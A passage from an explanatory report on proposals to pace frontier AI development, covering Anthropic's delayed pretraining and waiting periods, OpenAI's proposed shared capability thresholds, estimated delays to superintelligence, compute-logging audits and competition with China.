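Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and safeguards. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, it will wait longer. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay. During the delay, staff had found and fixed more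 than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The postponement happens once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. If each model has to help build the next, the number of cycles that fit in a year is 365 divided by the days needed to build a model plus the days of waiting:

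| Time to build a model | Cycles a year, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| almost none | no limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The 14-day wait makes little difference while a model takes half a year to build, but if building one took a week, the wait would cut the number of cycles by two thirds. In Burtsev's growth model, where delay limits how often gains can compound, the effect of an early gain might multiply by at most 1.2 in each cycle. With a new model every week and no wait, that effect could grow 13,000-fold in a year. A 14-day wait would limit the growth to about 24-fold, and a 60-day wait to less than threefold.

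Research continues during the wait, however, because the company can keep using its previous model. How much it loses depends on how fast its models are improving. If AI's contribution to research triples every year, a model that is 60 days behind contributes about 17 percent less than the newest one. If the contribution doubles every 30 days, the older model contributes 75 percent less. The wait therefore slows a runaway process much more than it slows the current one, which suits Amodei's purpose.

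Anthropic's rule also depends on training having a clear end. A company that updated a model every few hours, as Cursor does, could improve it in many small steps, none of which advanced the frontier much. It could also improve the model's scaffold without any training, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and a rule that counts time from the end of training would not cover that change.

### Stopping at a shared threshold

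On 22 November, a week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting capability directly. Companies would agree not to cross a common threshold until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as having a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, but Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

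Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. He expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, so its perplexity is 4. Another splits the word in two and gives each part a probability of one half, so its perplexity is 2, even though it predicted the word equally well. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring prediction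 per character would remove this distortion if everyone used the same texts. Pachocki's proposal also allows other measurements.

The companies already have their own thresholds for self-improvement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two. A model reached "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it made it possible to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI was to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

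Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set one threshold for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress, which METR estimates the company has about reached. A company whose pace had tripled would be past that threshold but could still be below OpenAI's "Critical" one. The companies also disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

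Amodei's fifth principle would give the government legal power to block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can judge individual models well enough for this. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

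### Are the waits long enough?

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even if six more generations of models separated us from an AI that nobody could stop, and no progress took place during the waits, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

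Waiting periods gain less time once research during them is taken into account. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's growth model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei argued in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

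Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar results. A 60-to-90-day wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

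These estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also assume a strong feedback loop. If AI's contribution grows slowly, a wait will delay progress even less, though there will also be less runaway progress to prevent. Lifland supports the waits but wants them to be longer, and would rather limit the computing power companies can use to improve AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

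### Could an outsider check?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The newsletter accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches found no commitment to publish a record of what the new model did during the wait.

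Amodei wants evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Responding to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank inspectors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was a draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further in most areas, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

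Auditors could in principle check whether companies obey limits on research, because research on large models uses a lot of computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who ran it, which model it used and how long it took. Auditors could then look for jobs in which a new model did forbidden research. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further measures.

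Someone would still have to classify each job. A better way to find a model's mistakes may make the model safer and supply training data that makes it more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than let capabilities research pass as safety work. They would largely ignore jobs that need little computing. This exemption is reasonable for a limit on total computing but less so for a waiting period, since a new model could produce a valuable research idea in a few minutes.

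### Would rivals catch up?

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This may explain why it adopted a 14-day wait while asking for a law that would impose 60 to 90 days on everyone at the frontier. Häggström rejects that reasoning, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do. Tech Trenches raises a different concern, that a company that has just raised billions can afford government testing and long waits more easily than a smaller one trying to reach the frontier.

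President Trump makes a similar argument about countries, citing the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's answer is to preserve the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres, which would give companies time to be careful.

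ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They copy proven techniques and train on the outputs of American models, so a slowdown in the United States would also slow them. The article concludes that limits on computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

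With Gould and Bostock's delay of 126 days, or about four months, a 60-day wait would use up most of a lead of six to seven months if China did not slow down at all. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than any estimate of the American lead and so would probably require an agreement with China.
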